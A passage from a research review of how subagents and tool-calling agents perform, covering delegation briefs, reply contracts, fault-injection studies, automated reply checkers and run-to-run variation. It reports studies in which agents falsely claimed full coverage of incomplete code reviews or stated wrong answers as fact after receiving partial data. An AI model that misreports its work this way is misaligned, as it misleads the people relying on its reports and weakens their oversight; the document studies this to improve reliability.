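| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

A report on an incomplete review counts as misleading if it claims full coverage or doesn't mention the gap. With subagents, the agents read more and found more defects, and fewer of the 600 reports were misleading. But when a review was incomplete, the report almost never disclosed it. Part of the higher rate of undisclosed gaps among incomplete reviews could be a selection effect, since the reviews that stayed incomplete with subagents may have been the ones least likely to produce an honest report.

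Of the two kinds of misleading report, false claims of full coverage fell from 207 to 98, while reports that didn't mention the gap rose from 69 to 85. This would be expected if subagents skipped files without reporting it, because a caller can't disclose a gap it has no record of. But Smyth and colleagues didn't trace where the information was lost. Agents without subagents had a full record of their own reading in context, and four in five of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. Better replies from subagents would therefore solve only part of the problem.

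### Small models with subagents

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from subagents for a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The model either used a search engine, a code runner and a file reader directly, or called three subagents, running on the same model, that handled those tools. With subagents, and with step-by-step reasoning switched on for the caller, Qwen3-8B did as well on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, as the four-times-larger Qwen3-32B did with direct tools. It beat the larger model on AIME, a mathematics competition.

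However, the setup with subagents also changed the caller's context. With direct tools, the model's context contained the full history of its work. With subagents, the caller instead received a compact record of its plan, its completed steps and their results, which Żywot and colleagues call structured memory. They also ran the subagents without this memory, so the two changes can be separated. All figures are percentages of correct answers for Qwen3-8B with caller reasoning on.

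| Benchmark | Direct tools | Subagents and memory | Subagents without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (assistant tasks) | 21.8 | 23.0 | 21.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.5 | 58.6 | 50.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 55.0 | 36.7 |
| MuSiQue (facts from several documents) | 13.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 |

Most of the 15-point gain on AIME can't come from delegation, because the reasoning caller made no tool calls there. It made five on GPQA. Without the memory, the AIME gain disappears and the GPQA gain shrinks from 13 points to 5. MuSiQue is the best evidence for the subagents. The caller used search heavily there, and without the memory it answered ten more of the 200 questions correctly than it did with direct tools. That gain is modest, and the caller still got more than four in five questions wrong.

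### Why the results differ

The tasks differ in how much reading they require. Finding a book's publication year takes a search or two, so delegating it to a fresh context saves very little, and the caller might still garble the question. Reviewing several hundred files takes much more reading. The files would have fit in every model's context window, but agents working alone tended to stop early, and dividing the files among subagents got more of them read.

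The requests also differ. In a file review, the caller can name a folder and the subagent will find exactly that folder. In the book questions, the caller had to describe something it knew only by title, and it guessed the rest. This explanation fits the results, but none of these experiments varied only the amount of reading or only the clarity of the request.

A comparison of two studies suggests that the choice of model doesn't by itself determine whether subagents help. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reported 61.7% of the planted defects without subagents and 82.7% with them. In *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 166 office tasks such as building a spreadsheet from course records, the same model's success rate fell by 21.7 percentage points when it could call subagents. The tasks weren't the only difference, because the model ran in different software and at a lower reasoning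 setting in *MS-Eval*. It also delegated almost indiscriminately there, using subagents on 93.5% of the tasks that annotators thought didn't need them.

Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max did better on the same office tasks, with success rates that each rose by 10.2 points, but not all of the benefit came from delegation. Ding and colleagues counted 130 tasks on which Kimi K3 succeeded after failing before, or succeeded more cheaply or in fewer steps. It never called a subagent on 89 of them. Its instructions for working with subagents seem to have changed how it worked alone.

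### What the request should contain

*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which one model searches the web through copies of itself. The system's instructions require the caller to brief each subagent like a colleague who has just joined the project. The brief must state what to find out and why it matters, what the caller has established, what remains uncertain, and which leads the caller has ruled out. It must also separate guesses from confirmed facts.

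That last rule addresses the false details in the book questions. A request that reads "*The Calamity Club*, type of work unknown, possibly a film" leaves the subagent free to report that it is a novel. Under the rule, the caller can still include details from memory, which is useful because they are often right.

In *MS-Eval*, Ding and colleagues wrote a model plan for each task that calls for subagents. In a plan for a literature survey, five subagents each read one paper, and every request must include the paper's exact title and identifier. The plan forbids requests that give only "paper row 3", because the subagent has never seen the table.

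### What the reply should contain

In one of its failures in *MS-Eval*, GPT-5.6 Sol was using subagents to report on teaching assistants' workloads. One subagent took only a few steps through the course records and returned a short summary that left out needed information. Other subagents relied on that summary to build the deliverables. The system failed after 41 steps, although the model had solved the same task alone in 21.

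The caller's instructions were to trust outputs that "satisfy their return contract", meaning the agreed contents of a reply. But the data subagent's standing instructions required only "concise, structured findings". Unless the caller wrote the contract into a request, the subagent could reply with a thin summary without violating its instructions.

The plan for the literature survey includes a proper return contract. Each subagent returns the paper's identifier, the method, dataset and main finding with their sources, the number of sections, and a note of anything missing or contradictory. The caller then checks that each of the five identifiers appears exactly once before anyone writes the report. That check would catch a subagent that read the wrong paper or returned nothing.

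It is hard to say how much such contracts help. When Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the complete plans, it solved about as many of the delegated tasks as it did alone. On the tasks it solved, it needed about 13% fewer steps, at a little over three times the cost. The plans also specified when to delegate and to which subagents, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the contracts.

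In Lan and colleagues' system, every important conclusion in a subagent's report needs a citation to a page that states or directly entails it. If the subagent saw only a search engine's snippet of the page, it must say so in the citation. Unsupported claims must be removed or marked with a warning. The caller must itself verify anything that would change the direction of the research.

Callers seem to use the citations. On GAIA, the model that Lan and colleagues trained on this pattern used 26.4% of its calls to open pages and 11.1% to search, and they say it tended to follow links from subagents' reports. The instructions as a whole also helped a model without this training. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7% without subagents, 50.0% with a bare subagent tool and 57.7% with the full instructions. Lan and colleagues didn't test the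 citation rule separately from the briefing rule or the encouragement to delegate more.

A caller that receives a citation still has to check the source. According to its description, the tool that opens pages in SearchSwarm returns a summary written for a stated goal. A caller that uses it to check a subagent's claim therefore compares one condensed reply with another, and if the goal is narrow, both could omit the same footnote. A word-for-word quotation, like those in the page reader's contract, is easier to check.

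Taken together, the failures suggest four things that a reply should carry. Here they are for the library's annual report, with an invented page length and an invented error:

| Part of the reply | Example | What the caller can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and source | "463,500 loans in 2025", with the sentence from the report and the page's address | Search the page for the sentence |
| Conflicts and qualifications | "The 2025 figure includes e-book renewals, which earlier figures leave out" | Reconsider whether the two years are comparable |
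| Coverage | "Read the first 100 of 140 kilobytes" | Request the rest of the page |
| Failures | "The library's statistics page returned a 403 error" | Try another source instead of repeating the request |

The second part would have helped with *The Calamity Club*, because the subagent's searches kept returning a novel. A subagent should also use this part to pass on signs of danger, which weaker subagents sometimes omit, as a later section describes.

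The caller doesn't have to rely on the subagent to report what it covered and what failed. The software that runs the subagent already handles every page request and error message, so it can attach a list of them to the reply. Smyth and colleagues measured coverage in a similar way, by matching the text that tools returned against the files, without asking any model. They found that the agents' own reports rarely mentioned gaps, which is a good reason to prefer a list compiled by a program. None of these studies tested whether callers make good use of such a list, though it would at least be short. Sending the caller the subagent's whole trace would also preserve the information, but as Stojanovska and colleagues point out, it would fill the caller's context with the material that delegation was supposed to keep out.

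## Whether the caller notices a wrong reply

Even a reply with all four of these parts can be wrong, and then the system depends on the caller to notice. Suppose the page reader returned 46,350 loans for 2025 instead of 463,500. The caller would calculate a fall of 89% and might ask again. If the reader swapped two digits and returned 436,500, the caller would calculate a plausible rise of 6%.

### Fault injection

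To find out how often agents notice, researchers use fault injection. They run an agent in a working environment, alter one tool result at a chosen step, and record what the agent does next. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, did this with six models on 24 tasks. The tools were Python programs that keep track of state, such as a file system, a travel-booking service and a trading account. The procedure had four steps:

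1. Run each task without a fault and save the final state of the environment.
2. Run it again with a program between the agent and its tools. At a chosen point, the program introduces one fault. It either returns an error (a timeout, a missing tool or a rejected argument name) or lets the call succeed and alters the result, for instance by moving a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.
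3. Let the agent continue. An altered result changes only what the agent reads, and the environment itself stays correct.
4. Score noticing, changing plan and recovering separately.

To measure whether an agent notices a fault, another language model reads the call, the result and what the agent wrote next, and decides whether the agent treated the result as a problem. This judge isn't told whether there was a fault. An agent counts as changing plan if its next action differs from the one that failed, and as recovering if the environment ends in the same state as in the same model's fault-free run. A single success rate wouldn't distinguish an agent that never noticed a fault from one that noticed but couldn't work around it, because both fail.

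### How often agents notice

Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed the 1,694 that either had no planned fault or reached it.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A successful, unaltered result | 26.8% |

Agents complained about more than a quarter of the results that were fine, so some of their complaints about wrong values probably had nothing to do with the fault. Suppose that an agent that misses a fault still complains at the usual rate $b$. If $d$ is the share of faults that agents really notice, the observed rate is

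$$d + (1-d)\,b$$

With a baseline of $b = 0.268$, the observed rates of 58.8% and 91.3% imply that agents noticed about 44% of the wrong values and about 88% of the explicit errors. The 44% is a rough estimate, since the 95% interval around the 58.8% alone runs from 46% to 71%. Agents may therefore miss more than half of the wrong values, though a reader who ignored the baseline would conclude that they catch most of them.

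Three of the six models reason at length before they act, and Kraishan compared each with a model from the same family that doesn't. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, well within the margin of error. The judge could score only what an agent wrote, so a model that spotted a problem and worked around it without mentioning it in writing was counted as having missed it. That could account for part of the pattern. One of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. Three pairs are too few to settle whether reasoning models are generally worse at noticing faults.

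These models are fairly old or small, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the recorded history of a half-finished e-commerce task. The history ended with the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit failure, and each model continued the task from there, so every model faced the same fault at the same point. The table gives the range across models.

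| | Correct value | Wrong value | Explicit failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identified the problem and acted on it | – | 21–34% | 47–59% |
| Final answer was right | 72–83% | 28–40% | 51–56% |

The noticing rates are lower than Kraishan's partly because Zhang and colleagues required the agent to act on the problem as well as mention it.

The kind of error also mattered. Agents noticed 34% of the errors that moved a number into a neighbouring range, but only 10% to 12% of the errors that gave a wrong category. In one of the paper's examples, a user mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens, and a profile tool labels the user's interest "blockchain". The label looks plausible by itself, so an agent can catch the error only by comparing it with the rest of the user's history. Much of what a page reader or subagent returns is hard to check in the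 same way, because it condenses a long text into a short description.

### Recovery after a wrong reply

In Kraishan's experiment, plausible wrong values hardly affected recovery. Agents reached the expected state in 60.4% of runs with such values and 63.3% of runs without faults. (Fault-free runs often differ from each other, as the next section explains.) Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%.

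This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the score covers only the final state of the environment. If an agent reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user, the environment is unaffected and the run counts as a recovery. Page readers and claim checkers mostly supply information, so a test that scores only the final state would miss most of the harm they can do. Zhang and colleagues scored the final answer instead, and wrong values cut the success rate in their tests roughly in half.

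Agents that noticed a problem and called the same tool again went on to answer correctly 65.5% of the time, compared with 38.7% for agents that noticed but didn't repeat the call. By design, repeating the original call returned the correct value. Some agents that called again had usable evidence but still failed because they misused it, for example by merging two topics when the instructions were to choose one.

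Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested recovery in more varied conditions with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Some faults affect a single call, so the agent only has to retry. Others last for the whole task, and the agent has to find another tool or, if there isn't one, stop and report the failure. With a prompt that warned them about faults, nine models recovered from 81% of temporary explicit errors but only about 28% of temporary wrong results. When the faults were permanent, they recovered from 38% of explicit errors and about 18% of wrong results.

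Using a larger model helps recovery only modestly. Among the six open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues tested, each tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in completing fault-free tasks but only 4.9 points in recovery, though six models give only a very rough trend. Size also made little difference in an earlier experiment on a different kind of mistake. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) inserted a call with a wrong argument value into an agent's history, much like a request about a song when the user meant a novel. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 13.6 points of task completion, and the 72-billion version lost 13.0. GPT-4o coped better, losing only 2.4 points.

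### Incomplete data and confident wrong answers

An agent that can't recover from a fault should at least say so. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tests whether agents do. The researchers built 30 tasks around real files, databases and a local web server, introduced nine kinds of fault, and compared the final answers of 2,100 runs with the known correct ones.

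| Agent | Correct | Admitted failure or gave no result | Wrong answer stated as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 got nearly as many answers right as DeepSeek-V4, but it stated wrong answers as fact more than three times as often. Success rates alone would not show this difference.

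The rate of confident wrong answers depended heavily on the kind of fault. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. When the operating system denied access to a file, 15.3% did, and 78.1% ended in an admitted failure. To check that the content of the reply caused the difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the step the same and changed only the reply. Runs ended in a confident wrong answer 35.2% of the time when the reply was misleading partial data, 19.8% when it was empty, and 16.0% when it was a message that the data was unavailable.

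Kaynar and colleagues call all of these wrong answers fabrications, but the term is too harsh for some of them. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. The agent invented nothing, but it didn't detect that rows were missing. The library's footnote is a similar case, since the caller receives two accurate figures and no sign of a problem.

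In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, though retrying is the obvious remedy. Writing out their reasoning did seem to help agents. When Kaynar and colleagues made them act without doing so, confident wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, and the rate rose for every model. This doesn't contradict Kraishan's finding about reasoning models, because the two experiments changed different things. All of Kaynar and colleagues' agents normally wrote some reasoning before each action, and their experiment removed it.

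### Why warnings help in some experiments

The evidence conflicts on whether telling the caller to be careful helps it notice wrong replies. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave models arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator. When the models reasoned step by step, adding a short disclaimer that the tool could be wrong, with a request to verify its output, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4 had less room to improve and went from 86% to 89%. Kraishan instead asked agents to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The share of wrong values they noticed went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

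Kraishan suggests that the difference arises because Sun and colleagues' models saw a single output, while Kraishan's agents had to notice an anomaly in the middle of a longer task. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents in ToolMaze were also mid-task, and a warning helped some of them a lot. The table shows the share of tasks completed when a tool returned one wrong result.

| Model | Without a warning | With a warning |
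|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.0% | 14.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 9.5% | 9.3% |

The wording may matter. Zhu and colleagues told agents in their prompt that a tool might be wrong, which Kraishan's line did not mention. They also told agents to check that fields were present and values reasonable, and to stop and report if no tool could do a required step.

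The errors also differed in how easy they were to check. Sun and colleagues' models could redo the arithmetic, and many of ToolMaze's wrong results were absurd, such as a physical impossibility or an irrelevant response. But a number that is 30% too high may not conflict with any information the agent has. Kaynar and colleagues found the same limit when they told agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value. Confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but went from 38% to 40% on partial data, where an agent that hasn't detected the missing rows can't follow the instruction.

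The choice of model also matters, as the MiniMax M2.7 results show, and Kraishan tested the extra line on only one pair of Claude models. Developers who want to rely on a warning should therefore test it with the caller they plan to use. A warning is more likely to work if it lists specific signs of trouble and includes instructions for handling them.

More checking doesn't guarantee better answers. Zhang and colleagues required three models to consider whether to verify each result before using it. GLM-5.2 then called the affected tool again more than three times as often, but success rates rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's didn't rise at all.

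### Ordinary tools and model-backed tools

These experiments mostly corrupted ordinary tools: Python functions, database queries, files and simulated services. Some of the workflows behind *RITE* used AI models as components, but Zhang and colleagues planted the errors themselves and didn't report results for those components separately. None of the studies reports how often callers notice mistakes that a language-model tool makes on its own.

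It is reasonable to infer that model-backed tools fail mostly silently, because a language model that lacks the answer can still write a fluent reply, as when a subagent guessed 1913 for the year of a 2026 novel. But ordinary tools fail silently too. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 scientific databases and similar resources that agents can use through a shared platform, and confirmed 91 silent failures that nobody had planted. Missing data was the most common problem. They also observed that the agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that a list might be incomplete. They give no rate for this.

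The closest thing to a direct test is a second experiment by Sun and colleagues. They showed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro an image with an object detector's output and had them accept or reject the output. The detector was a trained vision model that made natural mistakes, such as labeling a tomato as an apple. The two models' F1 scores, which combine the share of errors they caught with the share of their rejections that were right, were between 60 and 68 out of 100. The disclaimer that had worked so well with the calculator changed these scores by at most one point.

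The test had only 214 cases, and both models are now old. It was also easier than a real caller's job in one respect, because the models could see the image, whereas the caller of a page reader usually can't see the page. An evaluator could easily run a better test by collecting wrong replies that a page reader actually gave, inserting them into runs, and counting how often the caller objects.

Until someone does this, the published rates are only a rough guide to how callers treat model-backed tools. The real rates could be lower, since a language model's mistakes tend to fit the question, while many planted faults are visibly odd. Calling the tool again may also help less than it did in *RITE*, because the same model with the same prompt could leave out the same footnote.

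### Checking replies with code

Because callers miss so many wrong replies, some developers put an automatic check between the tool and the caller. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) does this with ordinary code. Its program learns rules that the results of normal runs always followed, for example that a price is positive or that one date never comes before another. When a new result breaks a rule, the program passes it on with a note that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could use, and the agent decides what to do.

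On difficult ToolMaze tasks with wrong results, the notes raised the completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the list of tools. In a separate comparison, notes without the list did no better than no notes, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. Agents apparently needed help deciding what to do next as much as they needed help noticing wrong results.

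This approach is weak at checking text. Panthi and Abdelfattah also tested faults based on real incidents, chosen by someone who hadn't seen the program's rules. With one of the two models they used, the program caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about a structured value, but only 6 of 27 that corrupted the content of a plausible passage. Such a check would miss most errors in a paragraph returned by a page reader. If the page reader returns figures in labelled fields with word-for-word quotations, code can check more of the reply.

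### When the reviewer is also a language model

*Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes Silent Error Review, a component of IBM's open-source toolkit for agents. After each tool call, a language model receives the user's question, the tool's reply and sometimes the tool's description, and judges whether the reply accomplished the task, partly accomplished it or failed. The component is meant to catch replies that count as technical successes but contain text such as "Service under maintenance".

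In a test on database questions, adding the review nearly doubled one measure of how many questions the agent answered fully or partly, and the agent needed fewer steps. Wright and colleagues don't report how often the reviewer rejected good replies or accepted bad ones. The reviewer should usually reject a maintenance notice, which plainly doesn't answer the question. It is much less likely to reject a wrong figure such as "436,500 loans in 2025", because it is given the same reply as the caller and has no access to the page.

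Kaynar and colleagues found out how badly a language-model reviewer can perform. In an early version of their system, a language model decided whether the agent's final answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. They replaced it with a series of narrower checks:

1. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
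2. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the agent has to restate its result.
3. For totals, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation from the rows that the agent retrieved. This runs before any rejection in step 1, since a correct total may not appear in any output.
4. A language model checks only whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

After a rejection, the agent could revise its answer once. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also watched each run and could give advice after an error appeared. Together, these measures raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of the gain may come from the quality of the advice, because the supervising model was stronger than any of the agents. Without the language-model check in step 4, 54.7% of answers were correct and 13.4% were confident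 but wrong.

The improvement was smallest on partial data, where agents needed it most. Confident wrong answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The supervising model acts only after an error, and a shortened table doesn't cause one. The recalculation doesn't help either, because it uses the same incomplete rows as the agent and gets the same total. To catch the mistake, a reviewer needs information the agent didn't have, such as the number of rows in the original table. For the library's report, that could be the full text of the page.

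Panthi and Abdelfattah compared their notes with another kind of language-model reviewer, which examined each tool call before it ran and could send it back up to five times. This reviewer raised completion by 3.75 points, which could be chance, and made the runs about six times as expensive. The notes raised completion by 15 points and added 7% to the cost. However, a reviewer that works before the call can't inspect its result, so the comparison provides little evidence about reviewers that read replies.

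### Verifying actions before a retry

An explicit error can also mislead the caller when a tool acts on the world. If the connection times out while an agent is sending a customer a message, the message may still have gone through, and a retry would then send it twice. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a wrapper that checks the state of the system first and retries only if the check shows that the first attempt failed. For an invoice, it would check that the record exists and has the right number and amount.

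At the highest fault level in the simulation, the share of runs with duplicate actions fell from 72% to 20% on a customer-registration task and from 76% to 20% on an invoice task. The benefit is probably smaller in practice. The experiment used one model and 25 runs per condition, and the comparison agent was instructed to retry without checking, an instruction a sensible developer wouldn't give.

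The wrapper also doesn't address wrong replies from a page reader. In the published algorithm, the check runs only after an ambiguous response such as a timeout, so a reply marked as a success isn't checked. Where the state of the system is unstructured text, Mansoor and colleagues suggest that a language model could do the checking, but they didn't measure how often it would be wrong. If it was wrong about whether a message had gone out, the customer would get the message twice or not at all.

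## Variation between runs and changes in the model behind a tool

The page reader may leave out the library's footnote today and include it tomorrow, even if the caller sends the same address and question. An evaluator who runs the assistant once sees only one of these outcomes. Repeating the run averages out variation from some causes but not others, so evaluators need to know what causes it.

### Why the same call returns different replies

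A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to these probabilities. A higher temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more common. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which ought to make the output repeatable.

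Even with random sampling turned off, a language model often doesn't give the same output each time it runs on the same input, because computers round numbers, and the order of an addition can change the rounded result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, the total rounds up to about 1.008. If it adds 0.0016 to 1.0 first, the sum rounds back to 1.0, and it rounds to 1.0 again after the computer adds 0.0027.

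The order depends partly on how busy the service is, so other people's use of the model can change a user's reply. Providers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects how the software splits up its sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls varying batch sizes the largest source of this kind of variation.

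Rounding changes the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in the other. Once one token differs, the rest of the reply can differ too. Raising the temperature doesn't avoid the problem. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), numerical variation can also affect randomly sampled text, mostly through tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.

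*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small test in which Qwen3-8B answered one fixed prompt at temperature zero, first alone and then in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output diverged from the original at the 58th token. It matched the original in batches of 32 and 128 and in a mixed batch of 128. The test shows that batching can change the output, but because it used only one prompt, it does not show how often this happens.

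Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores. They ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of graphics-chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy did not vary. AIME has only 30 problems, which exaggerates the variation. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy was 1 point.

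Developers who run their own models can use 32-bit arithmetic or software such as SGLang's deterministic mode, which keeps the order of the sums the same for every batch size. Both use more computing power. Developers who call a commercial model over the internet usually can't choose either option.

The material the tool reads can change too. *Firefly* (2026), which describes a way to generate training data from real tools, notes that weather and stock tools return different outputs for the same input over time. A library can correct its annual report, and a website that the page reader could open yesterday may block it today.

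### Changes behind an unchanged name

A provider can also replace the model behind a tool. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out that providers may release a new version under an old name without announcing it. OpenAI attaches a "system fingerprint" to its replies, which helps developers detect some of these changes. But the caller of a model-backed tool normally gets only the tool's text, without the fingerprint.

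Companies build their systems to make such replacements easy. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (Prasad, 2026) describes how Salesforce runs the models behind its agents. A configuration file specifies which model serves each component, so product teams can switch to another provider without changing code. They can also test a new model for one component on part of the traffic.

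A model's output can get worse even when the model has not been replaced. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's replies. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one bug sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another corrupted some outputs, and the third involved a compiler fault. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had identified the causes by September 12 and closed the incident on September 17. Using a fixed version of the model would not have prevented this, because the faults were in the systems that ran it.

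In spring 2026 the model was fine but the software around it was not. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in its products:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
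| An instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more | April 16 to 20 | With other prompt changes, it lowered coding quality, and one evaluation fell by 3% |

The changes affected Claude Code and the kit that developers use to build agents on it, but not the plain API, so a developer who tested the same model through the API during those weeks would have found nothing wrong. The length limit is a particular concern for subagents, because a subagent that must be brief is likely to cut qualifications first, such as the library's footnote.

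### How much callers vary

The behavior of a model that calls tools varies between runs even when the tools' behavior doesn't. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model did each task ten times at a temperature of 1.0, for 1,140 runs in all.

Yagubyan compared the runs in pairs. One measure, tool sequence similarity, is based on the number of tool names that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one run's sequence of calls into the other's:

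$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}$$

The average was 0.87. A second measure, argument consistency, compares the calls that two runs made at the same step. It is the number of argument values found in both calls divided by the number found in either, and it averaged 0.69. So the agents mostly used the same tools in the same order but varied the arguments they passed. Argument consistency was 0.52 for deliberately vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and 0.72 for clear ones.

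All ten tools were deterministic by design, so the study measures only the caller's variation. Yagubyan acknowledges that this may overestimate how consistent agents are in practice.

The design also limits the study's conclusion that variation in arguments is harmless. Argument consistency had no significant correlation with correct results, but the tools tolerated small differences in arguments. A contact lookup, for example, can return the same person for "Alice" and "alice". When the tool is a language model that reads a page, a small change in the question can determine whether the reply mentions a footnote. Variation in the choice of tools was associated with failure. Combinations of model and task in which the agent called tools in very similar sequences across runs had 90.2% correct runs, against 61.2% for the rest. Part of that association comes from the scoring, because a run counted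 as correct only if the agent had called every required tool.

Kraishan's fault-injection experiment found similar variation on longer tasks. When the same model did the same task twice without any fault, the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. This figure combines two comparisons. Ordinary repeats across all six models agreed in 58.3% of cases. Kraishan also compared runs with and without an extra line in the prompt for two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, and 78.1% agreed. An extra line is unlikely to make runs more alike, so these two models were probably more consistent than the other four. Without the 63.3% baseline, the 60.4% recovery rate after a plausible wrong value would look like damage from the fault.

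### More tasks or more repeats

An evaluator who wants a precise average score can add tasks or repeat the ones already in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. Tasks differ in difficulty, so the average depends on which ones happen to be in the test. Runs of the same task also differ. For $n$ tasks with $r$ runs each, the variance of the mean score is

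$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n r}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ is the standard deviation of the tasks' true average scores, and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the typical standard deviation between runs of one task. Suppose they are 0.4 and 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard error is the square root of the variance:

| Test | Total runs | Calculation | Standard error |
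|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, run once | 100 | √(0.16/100 + 0.09/100) | 0.050 |
| 100 tasks, run five times | 500 | √(0.16/100 + 0.09/500) | 0.042 |
| 500 tasks, run once | 500 | √(0.16/500 + 0.09/500) | 0.022 |

With the same 500 runs, adding new tasks cuts the error by more than half, while repeating the 100 tasks cuts it by about a sixth. Repeats can't bring the error below 0.040, because they reduce only the second term of the formula.

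Repeating runs can help even less on real data. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two prompts. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. But the models answered each problem in a single reply at a low temperature, and agents that take many steps may vary more.

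New tasks also cost more than repeats, because someone has to write them and work out the right answers. If a new task costs $c_p$ and a run costs $c_g$, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise result for a given budget comes from about this many runs per task:

$$r^* = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}}{\sigma_{\text{task}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

If a task costs $20 and a run costs 50 cents, the standard deviations above give $0.75 \times \sqrt{40}$, or about five runs per task. At these prices, five runs are sensible even though each adds little precision.

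An evaluator who runs each task only once also can't tell how much of the spread comes from the tasks and how much from the runs. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs to find out. They warn against treating 100 tasks with five runs each as 500 independent results. In their data, that mistake made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems.

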